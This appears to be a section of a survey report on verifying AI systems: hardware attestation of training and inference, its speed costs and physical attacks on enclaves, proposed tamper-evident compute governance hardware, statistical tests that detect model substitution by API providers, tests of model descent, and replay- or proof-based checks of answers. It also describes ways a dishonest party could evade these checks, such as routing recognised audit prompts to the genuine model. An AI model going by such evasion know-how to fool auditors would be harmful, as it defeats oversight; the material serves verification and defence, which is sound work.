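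The verifier also compares the measurement with an expected value. Someone has to supply that value, ideally by building the program from published source code and hashing the result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on whether the list of expected values is up to date.

AI models run mostly on GPUs, which need their own attestation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how this works with an Intel processor and NVIDIA's B200 chips. The processor isolates a virtual machine and signs a report on it, and the GPU signs a second report on its own state. The GPU releases the session keys only after both attestations pass. The hardware then encrypts the data and weights on the links between the processor and the GPUs,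 and between GPUs.

### Adding the model to the signed statement

The startup measurement normally leaves out the weights, because the program loads them later. The program can hash them as it loads them and ask the processor to include the result in a free field of the report. For the invented model Heron, whose tested version had the root hash R1, the field could hold

*H*( nonce ‖ *K* ‖ R1 )

where *K* is the public key that protects the customer's connection. The verifier knows the nonce, sees *K* when it connects, and takes R1 from the auditor's report, so it can compute the same hash and compare. Including *K* prevents a provider from answering the attestation request on an honest machine while a different machine answers the customer.

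The processor's signature shows only that the measured program put this value in the report. To conclude that Heron is answering, somebody must also read the program's source code and confirm that it hashes the weights it uses. The report doesn't cover a filter that runs on another server, or a system prompt that the operator can change after startup.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a system that uses one report to cover an agent's application, model, data and policy. Its designers formally proved that a result with a valid report came from a genuine Omega machine, assuming the hardware works as intended. Some commercial services also link attestation to individual answers. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a signed receipt for every response, which the customer can check against a fresh attestation.

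For training, the measured program would hash each dataset as it reads it, refuse any file outside the list that the developer committed to, and have the processor sign an entry at every checkpoint. The company's management could not then alter the record without changing the measurement. If no other data could enter the machines, the attestation could show that a particular book was not used in the run, which sampled replays cannot do. The book could still have influenced the model indirectly through another model's answers.

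### AICert

In 2024, Aguirre and Millet described AICert, a small working version of attested training built by the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security. AICert fine-tunes a model and produces a signed bill of materials for it. It relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component on the motherboards of most servers. As the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware, the bootloader and critical system files. It then ties the training procedure and data to the resulting weights. An auditor who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the certificate.

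AICert's certificate establishes which data went into fine-tuning, but it does not detect poisoned data, so somebody still has to inspect them. Aguirre and Millet therefore overstate what the certificate can do when they write that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors.

The prototype handled only fine-tuning, with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited it. It also used a virtual TPM, which the cloud provides in software, so a verifier had to trust Microsoft as well. A TPM records what software started on a machine but does not shield the GPU's memory from the operator. Aguirre and Millet planned to use Azure's confidential GPUs in the next version, which would shield that memory.

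### The cost in speed

Confidential computing means running work inside TEEs so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential computing vendor Confidential.ai, measured the overhead of this protection by running the same work on the same machine with it on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a similar comparison on an older chip.

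| Work | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One B200, standard serving software | 34–39% |
| One B200, patched software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Eight B200s, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
| One H100, Mistral-7B | 17.7% |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% |

In confidential mode, a GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed but loses time when the processor sends it commands and when it exchanges data with other GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the serving program vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added just over 2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 and reduced throughput by a third. Software that bundles the commands removes most of this loss. Bundling does not help with the loss in training,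 which comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

On the H100, users also waited about 21–30% longer for answers. Better software might reduce that delay too, since configuration made a large difference on the B200.

A training overhead of 10–13% is close to the 2–10% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate for their zero-knowledge design, and attestation covers the whole run, while their proofs cover only samples of it. However, Asad and Grunseid measured a single machine. Frontier training uses thousands of GPUs across many machines, and each machine would have to attest itself and exchange data only with other attested machines. Asad and Grunseid expect encrypted traffic between machines to be harder to handle, but did not measure it.

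### Providers that offer attested inference

Large providers have adopted confidential computing mainly to protect customers' privacy. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes Apple's deployed system as the state of the art. According to that paper, Google's claims are hard to verify because the code is closed and outsiders cannot inspect even the compiled program. The paper also reports that Anthropic had published only a high-level white paper.

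Two more companies joined them in late 2026. Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault in September and plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). OpenAI announced on 25 November that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that customers' prompts stay encrypted while OpenAI's models process them in "attested confidential environments".

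Even if users are assured that a provider cannot read their prompts, the provider could still be serving a cheaper, compressed copy of the model. To show which model is running, the measured program would have to check the model's weights against a published root hash. It could check the safety filters in the same way. Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and attestation can support safety guardrails as well as privacy.

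An attestation can also correctly report software that does not protect anyone. *Is private inference real yet?* rates smaller services on their attestations. In May 2026, the Phala models offered through the service RedPill started from a developer version of the software that let the operator log in to the machine. The instruction that allowed the login was part of the measured startup script, so the chip attested it accurately. The attestation from Chutes, another supplier, lacked the details a customer would need to check the code. Tinfoil earned a better rating because none of the settings its operator controlled could affect how it handled prompts.

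### Trust in the maker and the machine's owner

Anyone who obtained a manufacturer's root key could certify fake chips, and anyone with the key of one genuine chip could sign false reports that appear to come from that chip. A foreign government might also suspect that the manufacturer's home government could order the company to issue false certificates.

The protected hardware can also have flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a flaw, presented in 2026, that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports without physical access to the machine.

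Physical access is a more lasting problem. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the latest of these attacks as cheap and simple. The researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, say it also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because that relies on the processor's attestation.

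The manufacturers did not dispute the findings. Intel maintained in a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that such physical attacks are out of scope. In a longer statement, Intel (2025) acknowledged that attackers could use two of the published methods to reach attestation keys, and advised anyone who relies on a machine to find out how well its owner protects it physically. AMD also considered such attacks out of scope and announced no mitigation (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

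According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), chip makers have given up resistance to physical attacks to keep the slowdown very low, so users must trust the cloud company to guard the hardware. Research systems often assume this protection too. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), which attests properties of large generative models, assumes that an attacker controls the host machine but excludes physical attacks.

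This may be acceptable for a bank that rents a protected machine. The bank mostly fears a hacker or a rogue employee, and the cloud company has locked buildings and a reputation to protect. But when a regulator checks a developer that owns its data centre, the developer has both a motive to cheat and physical access to the hardware. It can work on a machine for months without anyone noticing. If it extracts one chip's key, it can sign reports about computations that never took place, and a remote verifier will find nothing wrong with them.

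An attestation also does not show where the chip is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying each report to hardware in a known data centre, and tests the method on Google's cloud. *Mind the Gap* explains that this combines a root of trust from the chip's manufacturer with one from the data centre's operator, and that Intel has announced a related feature, Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator's signature helps if the developer rents its machines from an independent company, but it adds little for a company such as Google, which develops models and runs its own data centres.

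### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Some researchers want to build hardware that would remain trustworthy even while the inspected party holds it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt them and sign claims about them. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, a separate mechanism would erase the secret keys, and the owner could configure it to disable the AI chip permanently as well.

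The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their observations into one signed claim, for example that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure. A current TEE reports only on the program someone chose to run inside it, but a guarantee processor would observe everything its chip did. The processors could therefore also support a claim that no run above a certain size had taken place on those machines.

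The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. For instance, it could block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months. A group of states might have to approve each change to the rules. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system of this kind could be abused. A version that only verifies claims would give governments less power over the chips' owners.

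The design would not cover chips made without it. The processor also could not distinguish a search for software flaws to repair from a search for flaws to exploit. Everyone would have to trust the factories that made the enclosures and processors. Petrie and colleagues would publish the design and let experts take sample devices apart to confirm that they match it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this with two other ways to count a chip's operations. One places 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each tracking a computing allowance. They would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but no enclosure would protect them. The other uses the performance counters already on current chips. This would be the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because the counters were meant for debugging and their readings pass through the chip's firmware.

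### Tamper-evident enclosures and network observers

It is difficult to build an enclosure that keeps out a determined state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that verification needs only tamper-evident hardware, which may fail to stop an intrusion but leaves traces that an inspector can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections use a similar standard. Tamper-evident hardware would deter Shavit's covert adversary, which will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. However, a developer could sign false reports between an intrusion and the next inspection, so the overseer would have to doubt every report since the last successful inspection.

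As an interim step, Petrie and colleagues suggest combining existing confidential computing with a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, seals, sensors and cameras would protect the server, which would wipe its memory if a sensor detected an intruder. The seals and cameras could be added to machines already in use.

Cankaya and colleagues do not rely on any chip that both sides have to trust. Their gateway device sits on every link between a data centre and the outside world, hashes the traffic and sends the hashes to the overseer. An optical splitter, a passive part that divides a beam of light, gives the developer a copy of everything the device sends, so the developer can confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes. The gateway also rewrites the parts of network messages where a developer could hide information. It cannot stop a secret training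 run inside the building, but it would make the results hard to send out through the observed links. Inspectors would still have to watch for hidden connections and for people who carry data out.

The hashes are useful only when the overseer demands some of the original data and checks it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes doing these checks in rooms with no outside connection, on several different kinds of computer, so that no single compromised machine could decide the result. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that both sides in such a system need to trust only simple analog parts that they can inspect.

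### How long the hardware would take

| Hardware | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of the network gateway | The cost of a small team for a few months | Cheap parts, including passive splitters |
| One retrofitted version of the guarantee processor | Under two years to design and test | Literature and talks with experts |
| Verification of data centres | A few years, with serious effort | Narrow-purpose devices and one jointly verified data centre |
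| Full guarantee processors and enclosures | "Several years" | Difficulty of physical security and of the protocols |
| Operation counters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to deploy | Development by leading chip firms |
| Custom chips fit for verification | 6 to 10 years | All stages from specification to installation across clusters |

The retrofit estimate comes from Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, who doubt that existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state. The data-centre estimate comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports the figures for operation counters.

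Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the longest estimate, six to ten years to specify, design, formally verify, manufacture, certify and install new chips. They expect open designs to take even longer because countries would have to agree on them. They use the estimate to argue for their own zero-knowledge method, which they say could reach a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. Ammann and Dalrymple, who advocate hardware in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, consider the alternative, cryptographic proofs, far too expensive for AI.

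Much of the disagreement comes from measuring to different end points. The estimates for developing and deploying operation counters add up to five and a half to eight years, which largely overlaps with the estimate of six to ten. The 36 months end at a proof of concept, so they are more fairly compared with the two years for a tested retrofit. Retrofits and network gateways also work with chips already in data centres, while a new chip can attest only the work that developers move onto it.

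## Testing from outside which model is answering

Most customers of a hosted model receive no hardware attestation. They, and auditors who have no agreement with the provider, can only send prompts and read replies. Asking the model its name does not help. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and that a system prompt could make any substitute give the name of the model it replaced. A dishonest provider can also invent the identifiers it returns with each answer.

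The problem already affects published research. Shadow APIs are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often more cheaply or in countries where the developer does not sell it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from three of these services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the shadow services.

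### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model's output is partly random, so two copies of the same model will often answer the same prompt differently. An auditor therefore has to compare many answers. The auditor sends each prompt in a set several times to the endpoint, and the same number of times to a trusted reference copy with the same settings.

The next step is to measure how far the two sets differ. One common measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses the average similarity *S* between pairs of answers:

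gap = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × *S*(reference, endpoint)

If both sets come from the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and the gap is close to zero. Suppose the prompt asks for a colour, the reference answers "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, and the endpoint answers "blue" 40% of the time and "red" 60%. If matching answers score 1 and differing answers score 0, the average similarity is 0.58 within the reference set, 0.52 within the endpoint's set and 0.46 across them. The gap is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18.

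The auditor then has to check whether chance could explain such a gap. One way is to mix all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and compute the gap again, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the match, which means an honest endpoint has a 5% risk of failing.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced this approach to auditing language models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against copies that a provider had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical mark). Power is the chance of detecting a real difference. More than half the time, the test also detected fine-tuning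 on just 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. Eleven endpoints did not match the reference at either of two standard levels of precision. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results do not show that anyone had swapped the model, because compression or an error in the serving software can also change the answers. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that could have this effect.

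### Fingerprints from single words

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) made the test cheaper by asking for one-word answers. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own biases. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Asking 165 models ten such questions in four languages cost $34.44 in total.

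Bruckner compared the answers by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For a given question and language, the median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models. An auditor can average the divergence over all 40 combinations of question and language and accept the endpoint if the result is below a threshold. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With only eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, both rates rose to 10.6%.

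These error rates are too high for the test to support an accusation. If five out of 100 endpoints were dishonest, the full test would flag about five dishonest endpoints and seven honest ones. It is better suited to choosing which endpoints to test more thoroughly.

How a provider serves a model also affects the fingerprint. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Ten of those pairs differed more than some pairs of different models do. Even GPT-4 had a divergence of 0.392 between Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI's own service. Bruckner lists updated weights, authorised compression and caching as possible innocent explanations.

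### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

A provider can send only a fraction ρ of its requests to a cheaper model, so that most answers still come from the model it claims to use. The auditor must detect the substituted answers without accusing honest providers that use different temperatures, default system prompts or penalties for repeated words. A test that tolerates all these settings can lose its ability to detect substitution. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adapted the test by Gao and colleagues to tolerate them and found that it then had no power to detect substitution at ρ = 10% with 200 requests.

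Their own method, API-TAIL, uses the fact that a provider's settings shift all the answers together, while substitution adds a few answers that look odd for the claimed model. The auditor runs the claimed model and calculates how surprising each token of an answer is, meaning how low a probability the model gave it. The score of an answer at temperature *T* is

*z*(*T*) = Σ ( *s*ᵢ − *H*ᵢ ) ÷ √( Σ *σ*ᵢ² )

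where *s*ᵢ is the surprise of token *i*, *H*ᵢ is the surprise the model would produce on average at that point, and *σ*ᵢ² is its variance. A typical answer scores near 0, and a score above 3 is rare.

The auditor does not know the provider's real settings, so the program tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one at which the batch's scores add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the shift the settings caused. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3.

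To set the limit for this count, the auditor generates answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that 95% of simulated honest audits do not exceed. The largest of these counts is the limit. In one of the main tests, the limit was 5 out of 200, so a sixth odd answer would flag the endpoint.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 honest endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, two models with public weights, and no endpoint failed more than 6.9% of its audits. At ρ = 10% and 200 requests, API-TAIL detected substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions.

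### What an audit costs at a low and a high ρ

Suppose a company sells access to Qwen3.8-27B but answers some requests with the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. The auditor sends ordinary user prompts and leaves the settings at the provider's defaults. Mei and colleagues report these chances of detection for one version of this case:

| Share of requests diverted (ρ) | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
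|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 19% | 30% |
| 10% | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| 25% | 82% | 98% | 100% |

An audit with 200 requests cost at most $0.155 in fees and, for long answers, took about eight minutes on one GPU. If fees and GPU time rise in proportion to the number of requests, an auditor would detect the substitution 82% of the time at ρ = 25%, using about 8 cents and four GPU-minutes. At ρ = 5%, even an audit with 400 requests would miss the substitution 70% of the time and would use about 31 cents and 16 GPU-minutes. Five independent audits of that size would raise the chance of detection to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, using about $1.55 and 80 GPU-minutes.

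The low-ρ audit is still cheap, but it takes 20 times as many requests and gives an honest provider more chances to fail. The calibration limits the false-alarm risk to 5% per audit, so an honest endpoint could have up to a 23% chance of failing at least one of five audits. In practice the risk may be much lower, since no honest Qwen endpoint failed more than 0.2% of the 200-request audits under these conditions.

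Sending more requests does not always make a substitution easier to detect. When the Qwen3.6-27B answers came from the developer's own platform instead of another provider, API-TAIL detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and ρ = 25%. Audits can also miss compression. With short answers, endpoints that used 4-bit weights failed at most 1.3% of their audits.

The result also depends on which configurations the auditor lists as legitimate. When the list omitted repetition and similar penalties, the Qwen developer's own endpoint failed 27% of the audits with short answers. Another endpoint, whose provider openly adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of the audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The test correctly detected a changed configuration there, but an auditor who took the result as proof of different weights could have falsely accused the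 provider.

An auditor who suspects partial substitution may also be able to estimate the fraction of requests diverted to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents IRIS, a method that makes this estimate from replies to random-generation prompts.

### References for closed models and long conversations

API-TAIL needs the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. They can still compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service. *KBF* (2026) does this with factual questions near the limit of a model's knowledge. In tests on 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

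This leaves nobody to check the developer, which controls both the product and the reference. Gao and colleagues point out that an auditor can save answers from an endpoint and compare them with later ones. The comparison can reveal a change, but it can't show that the first answers came from the model the developer named.

A reference can also mislead if it comes from a different kind of conversation. Tian considers a reseller that uses the genuine model for the first four turns of an eight-turn conversation and then switches to a cheaper one. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with every request, so later turns cost more, and the switch saves 52–61% of the bill. The cheaper model also tends to imitate the style of the earlier answers. When Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5.5 in this way, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 87% to 54%.

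Asking for random numbers still exposed the substitutes but also caused false alarms. In new conversations, Gemma 3 27B gave 3 as its random digit 94% of the time, but in long ones it gave 7 in 77% of cases. An auditor who used the new conversations as the reference would have flagged the genuine model every time.

Tian's solution, LINEUP, sends the same conversation to the official service. In the main test, the auditor collected four official replies at each of four turns and ranked the reseller's reply among them by how typical it was of the claimed model. An honest reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, so it comes last a fifth of the time. The auditor therefore has to combine results from several turns. After four turns, LINEUP detected 81% of the substitutions and flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. For Sonnet, the 16 official replies cost about $0.45.

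### Tests that a provider can recognise

A dishonest provider can look for audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner argues that one-word questions are hard to filter because an auditor can phrase them in endless ways, but leaves testing rephrased questions to later work. Tian's results weaken this argument. A simple classifier trained on several known types of audit question, including random-number questions, detected 98% of such questions and misclassified 1% of real user requests as audit questions. A provider could train a similar filter from published papers.

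KBF's factual questions were harder to spot. The classifier recognised none of them with no examples, and 40% with one. API-TAIL and LINEUP avoid the problem by using ordinary requests, though a provider could still give better service to an account it knows belongs to an auditor.

### Identity checks prepared with an auditor

A cooperating provider can let an auditor prepare the test before the model is deployed. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, use the reasoning summaries that many services show beside their answers. In their system, SUMMARK, the auditor registers each model and uses a secret key to assign it about 30% of the vocabulary, with limited overlap between models. The auditor then trains an adapter that makes the model use its assigned words more often in summaries. The paper assumes that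 the provider, which runs the adapter, cannot copy it or learn the key.

Later, the auditor needs only a summary and the name of the claimed model. The auditor counts the assigned words in the summary and compares the total with what is normal for that model. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, SUMMARK detected an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics tasks, 97.5% on general tasks and 100% on programming tasks. The best text classifier without such marks averaged 87%, 52% and 75%. The main tests covered four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

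SUMMARK verifies only the summary, so a provider could generate the summary with the registered model and the answer with a cheaper one. Rewriting the summaries across two languages reduced average detection on mathematics to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute model trained to imitate marked summaries passed as the claimed model 63% of the time.

### Whether one model descends from another

An overseer may also want to know whether a developer built its model from someone else's, and the model's answers can provide clues. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of the model with the most similar fingerprint, and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from the same model usually are.

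Further training can erase such clues. NVIDIA has disclosed that it built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, yet the model's answers were closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model. A mismatch in outputs therefore doesn't rule out that one model was built from another, and similar training data could also produce a match.

Weights provide stronger evidence when the investigator can get them. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, rely on the arbitrary order of the units inside a network's layers. If two models started from different random weights, unit 17 in one should resemble unit 17 in the other only by chance. Fine-tuning normally leaves the units in place. The test pairs each unit with the most similar one in the other model and checks whether the pairs keep their original order. For independent models every order is equally likely,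 so the investigator can calculate exactly how likely a match is by chance.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. Developers had made one of the models by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. Someone who copies a model can defeat this test by shuffling the units, without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that realigns the units first. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it still works after someone shuffles the units or even retrains individual layers. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

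*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that several existing fingerprints largely detect similar training data rather than descent, and proposes one based on traces of the random starting weights. Comparing weights can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because it has its own random start.

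### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the South Korean startup Sionic AI, alleged that a rival, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Solar was competing in a government programme for domestic AI models. According to KoreaTechDesk, the programme required models to start from random weights and have a complete, traceable training history.

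Ko's main evidence was a cosine similarity of up to 0.99 between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the numbers passing through each layer. Upstage held a public session the next day. Digital Today reports that its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, presented training logs and checkpoints there. Kim said the disputed weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model and naturally look alike in independent models. In response to a claim that Solar had reused the other model's tokenizer, he said the two tokenizers shared only 41% of Solar's vocabulary, while related tokenizers usually share more than 70%.

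Cosine similarity is misleading here because LayerNorm weights are mostly positive. The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first turns cosine similarity into correlation, which is −1 for these lists.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made this correction and withdrew the earlier technical conclusion. The correlation between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, correlated at 0.02 with each of them, while INTELLECT-3, a known derivative of GLM, correlated at about 1.0 with GLM.

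These comparisons should have come before the accusation. A similar argument had followed the 2025 claim that Huawei's Pangu model came from Qwen, a claim based on the method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued for days over the correlation alone until someone showed the usual values for unrelated models. They consider a false accusation the worst error a descent test can make, so their tool prints those usual values beside every score.

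The corrected figures removed Ko's evidence but did not prove that Upstage had trained Solar from scratch. Sionic AI itself cautions that LayerNorm weights alone cannot show whether it did, and the ministry in charge of the programme ordered further verification. Training logs and checkpoints are more direct evidence, especially if the developer committed to them before anyone raised a doubt.

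## Proving which model produced an answer

Tests based only on a model's answers sometimes wrongly flag honest providers and miss careful cheats, and outsiders cannot use them on a developer that controls the only reference copy. A provider can give customers better evidence by letting a trusted party repeat the computation behind an answer, or by supplying a zero-knowledge proof that a committed set of weights produced it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers also want such checks for themselves, because the checks would reveal whether an insider or intruder had tampered with a model on the company's own servers.

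### Repeating an answer token by token

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. Someone with the complete answer can check it faster, because a GPU can process all the tokens in parallel. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the checker checks whether the provider returned the token the model would have produced.

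The checker should feed the provider's own tokens into the reference copy, rather than let the copy write its own answer and compare the two texts. Rounding differs slightly between chips, so two tokens that score 14.02 and 14.01 on the provider's machine may come out in the opposite order on the checker's. If the copy is writing its own answer, it can then pick a different token, and the texts can differ from that point on even if the same model produced both. If the copy is given the provider's tokens, a near tie counts as one tiny discrepancy and does not affect the rest of the comparison.

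Most services also choose tokens partly at random. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the checker use the same random seed, which makes the choice almost fully predictable. A common sampling method adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "blue" scores 2.0 and "red" scores 1.5, and the seed adds 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the model must answer "red". A checker whose chip computes scores of 2.01 and 1.49 gets totals of 2.31 and 2.59, and also picks "red". If the provider had returned "blue", the checker would have found it 0.28 below "red", far more than rounding can explain. A compressed or different model produces many such gaps over a long answer.

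This method, Token-DiFR, distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens of output. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sample from the altered model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.) It also detected sampling errors and simulated software bugs. API-TAIL, which has no shared seed, rarely detected 4-bit weights when answers were short. The provider does no extra work, because the tokens are the evidence. For models with public weights, anyone can already send requests at temperature zero, which needs no seed, and replay the answers on a trusted copy. *DiFR* includes a small study of this kind on outside providers of Llama 3.1 8B.

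### Fingerprints of a model's activations

Each token also produces thousands of activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. They give more evidence of which model ran than the chosen token does, because even a small change to the weights shifts many of them. But for 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer's activations alone take up 262 kilobytes, too much to keep for every answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 258 bytes.

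TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar results for similar inputs, because an ordinary hash cannot allow for rounding. The provider finds the largest activations and encodes their positions and sizes in a short polynomial. The checker runs the same tokens through a trusted copy of the model and compares its largest activations with the recorded ones, allowing for small differences. In tests by Ong and colleagues, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, including when the provider and the checker used different types of GPU.

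Such a fingerprint shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model generate the answer, then run the claimed model over the finished text and record genuine activations. This would still save money, because reading a finished text in one parallel pass costs less than writing it token by token. To catch this, the checker also has to test the choice of tokens, as Token-DiFR does. *DiFR* also introduces a fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which detected 4-bit compression from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999 and required 25–75% less data than earlier methods.

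### Replays that match exactly

As with training, an allowance for rounding leaves a cheat some room. *EigenAI* (2026) removes the allowance by making the computation reproducible bit for bit. The output then depends only on the model, the type of chip, the prompt, the seed and the decoding settings:

*F*( model, chip, prompt, seed, settings ) → output

Anyone who has these inputs can run *F* again, and two parties in a dispute only have to see whether their outputs are equal.

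Software that makes answers reproducible usually runs more slowly. *LLM-42* (2026) reduces the slowdown by generating tokens at normal speed, then checking them with the same model under a fixed order of arithmetic. If the tokens differ, the program goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. An operator can switch this on only for requests that need it, such as audits, which saves computing but reveals to the provider which requests belong to an audit. For a surprise inspection, every answer that an auditor might later choose has to be reproducible.

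Checking an answer by recomputing it takes no more computation than producing it, and often much less. But the checker needs the weights, hardware large enough to run them, and the customer's prompt. Customers of an open model can run this check, and so can a developer that wants to check the cloud companies that host its model. For a closed model, the developer would have to trust an auditor with its most valuable files, and customers would have to trust the auditor's report.

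### How a proof replaces the trusted checker

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check the computation without the weights. For Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, the procedure would go like this:

1. The provider computes a commitment to Heron's weights and publishes it.
2. A customer sends a prompt, and the provider returns an answer.
3. The provider repeats the computation and keeps a trace of it, meaning every multiplication, rounding and other operation along the way.
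4. A program turns the trace into a proof that these operations started from the prompt, used the committed weights, followed the model's published rules and led to the answer.
5. The customer's program checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

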